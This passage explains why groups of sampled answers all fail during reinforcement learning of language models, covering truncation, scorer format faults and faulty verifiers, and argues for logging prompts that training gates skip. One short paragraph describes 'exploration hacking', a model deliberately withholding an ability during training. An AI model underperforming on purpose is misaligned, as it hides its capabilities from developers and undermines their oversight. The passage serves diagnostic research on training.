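The slow prompts may improve so little because their right answers come from bad reasoning, but the cause is still unclear. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning behind correct answers, and it gave lower marks on these prompts. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a solid region. It treated the region as a flat square, multiplied the area by an irrelevant fraction and still got the correct answer, 32. Reinforcing such an answer wouldn't teach the model much about finding volumes.

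### Four reasons why every answer fails

A model may be unable to do the task. Verma describes an early run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. Starting with an easier task fixed the problem. Such a failure shows only what the model cannot do at that point in training, as Sun and colleagues demonstrated by using a partial-credit warm-up on their unsolved puzzles.

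The trainer may also have drawn too few samples, in which case more sampling will eventually turn up a success.

A fault in the task, the judge or the setup can make a capable model fail every time. When Verma trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle, the first version of the run limited answers to 256 tokens, which cut off every answer, so they all failed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* reports a similar problem with a larger model tested at a limit of 1,024 tokens. The scoring program couldn't read 79% of the answers, and 66% of the prompts counted as hard.

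The required format can have the same effect. On the MATH benchmark, Raj and colleagues used a scorer that expected the final answer in a box. Before reinforcement learning, their model boxed 55% of its answers, and the scorer accepted 91% of those but only 1.5% of the rest. After training, the model boxed 92% of its answers, and this change accounts for about 95% of the measured gain. Raj and colleagues didn't regrade the unboxed answers, so they don't know how many were right.

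A faulty verifier can also hide a weakness by scoring failures as successes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of systematic verifier errors, describes runs in which the model gets the maximum reward whether or not it solves the task. Every answer in a group then appears correct, and a gate drops the group as if the model had mastered the prompt. A developer who checks only the failed groups would miss the weakness.

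Finally, a model might deliberately withhold an ability it has. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning in sufficiently capable models.

The reward is zero in all of these cases except when the verifier accepts wrong answers, so counting failed groups doesn't distinguish them. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Prime Intellect, a company that makes training software, tells developers whose reward is always zero to try easier examples or a stronger model, raise the token limit and look for bugs in the scoring. Running a known correct answer through the verifier takes seconds, and if the verifier rejects it, drawing more samples won't help.

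### Logging the skipped prompts

Defenders of gates can reasonably reply that a gate can make weaknesses easier to find if the trainer records the dropped prompts, samples some of them again later and reports the results by category. The trainer already has the information a developer needs, because a gate has to identify a failed group before dropping it. In the algebra and geometry example, a chart of dropped groups by subject would show the problem.

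Whether skipping hides what a model cannot do depends largely on what the trainer records. *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for verl-omni, a library that trains image generators, defines a metric for the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. This metric counts complete failures and complete successes together.

*Composition-RL* (2026) shows why groups in which every answer is wrong should be counted separately from groups in which every answer is right. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems, and late in the run only about 3,000 were still useful. The model answered most of the others correctly every time. Verma recommends logging the two kinds of group separately, because the remedy is easier tasks for the first and harder tasks for the second.

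Several teams do at least part of this. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.metrics* includes a function that calculates the share of prompts with at least one correct answer, and subtracting that from one gives the share with none. Prime Intellect's *Training* guide describes separate charts for each training task, showing average reward, the share of answers cut off and the share of runs with errors. Those charts would help a developer tell a weak model from a faulty setup.

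*Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, tracks the share of prompts for which no answer earns any reward across four model families. Sampling 12 answers instead of 8 lowered this share for one of the models, so some of its failures came from too few samples. The measure leaves out prompts whose answers earn only partial credit, so it undercounts failures if only a full score is acceptable. *Beacon* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, reports how many groups of answers that were all wrong became useful after the trainer gave the model hints and sampled again.

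Published runs that combine logging, resampling and a breakdown by category are hard to find. The resampling wouldn't need much compute. A developer could pick 100 dropped prompts at random and sample 64 answers to each. Those 6,400 answers are about as many as three training steps produce in a run that draws eight answers to each of 256 prompts per step. If a prompt failed all 64 times, the developer could rule out a pass rate above 4.6% for that prompt with 95% confidence.

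The log should store the number of successes and attempts for each prompt, not just a mark that the trainer skipped it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* compared two ways of using 128 attempts per prompt. Two lists of hard prompts overlapped by 88% when it pooled all the attempts, and by 79% when it split them into four blocks of 32 and kept only the prompts that counted as hard in every block. Saving some of the answers would also help. The study hadn't stored the text from training, so it couldn't check whether the slow prompts had suffered from right answers with bad reasoning.

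Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this kind of log. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* also trained models after removing hard prompts by two rules. One rule removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%, but the resulting models differed by less than one point on new problems. The experiment was too small to measure such a small difference reliably, so it doesn't prove that the removed prompts were unimportant. Still, a developer who looked only at the final score would have had little reason to suspect that one model had lost so much more of the usable signal.
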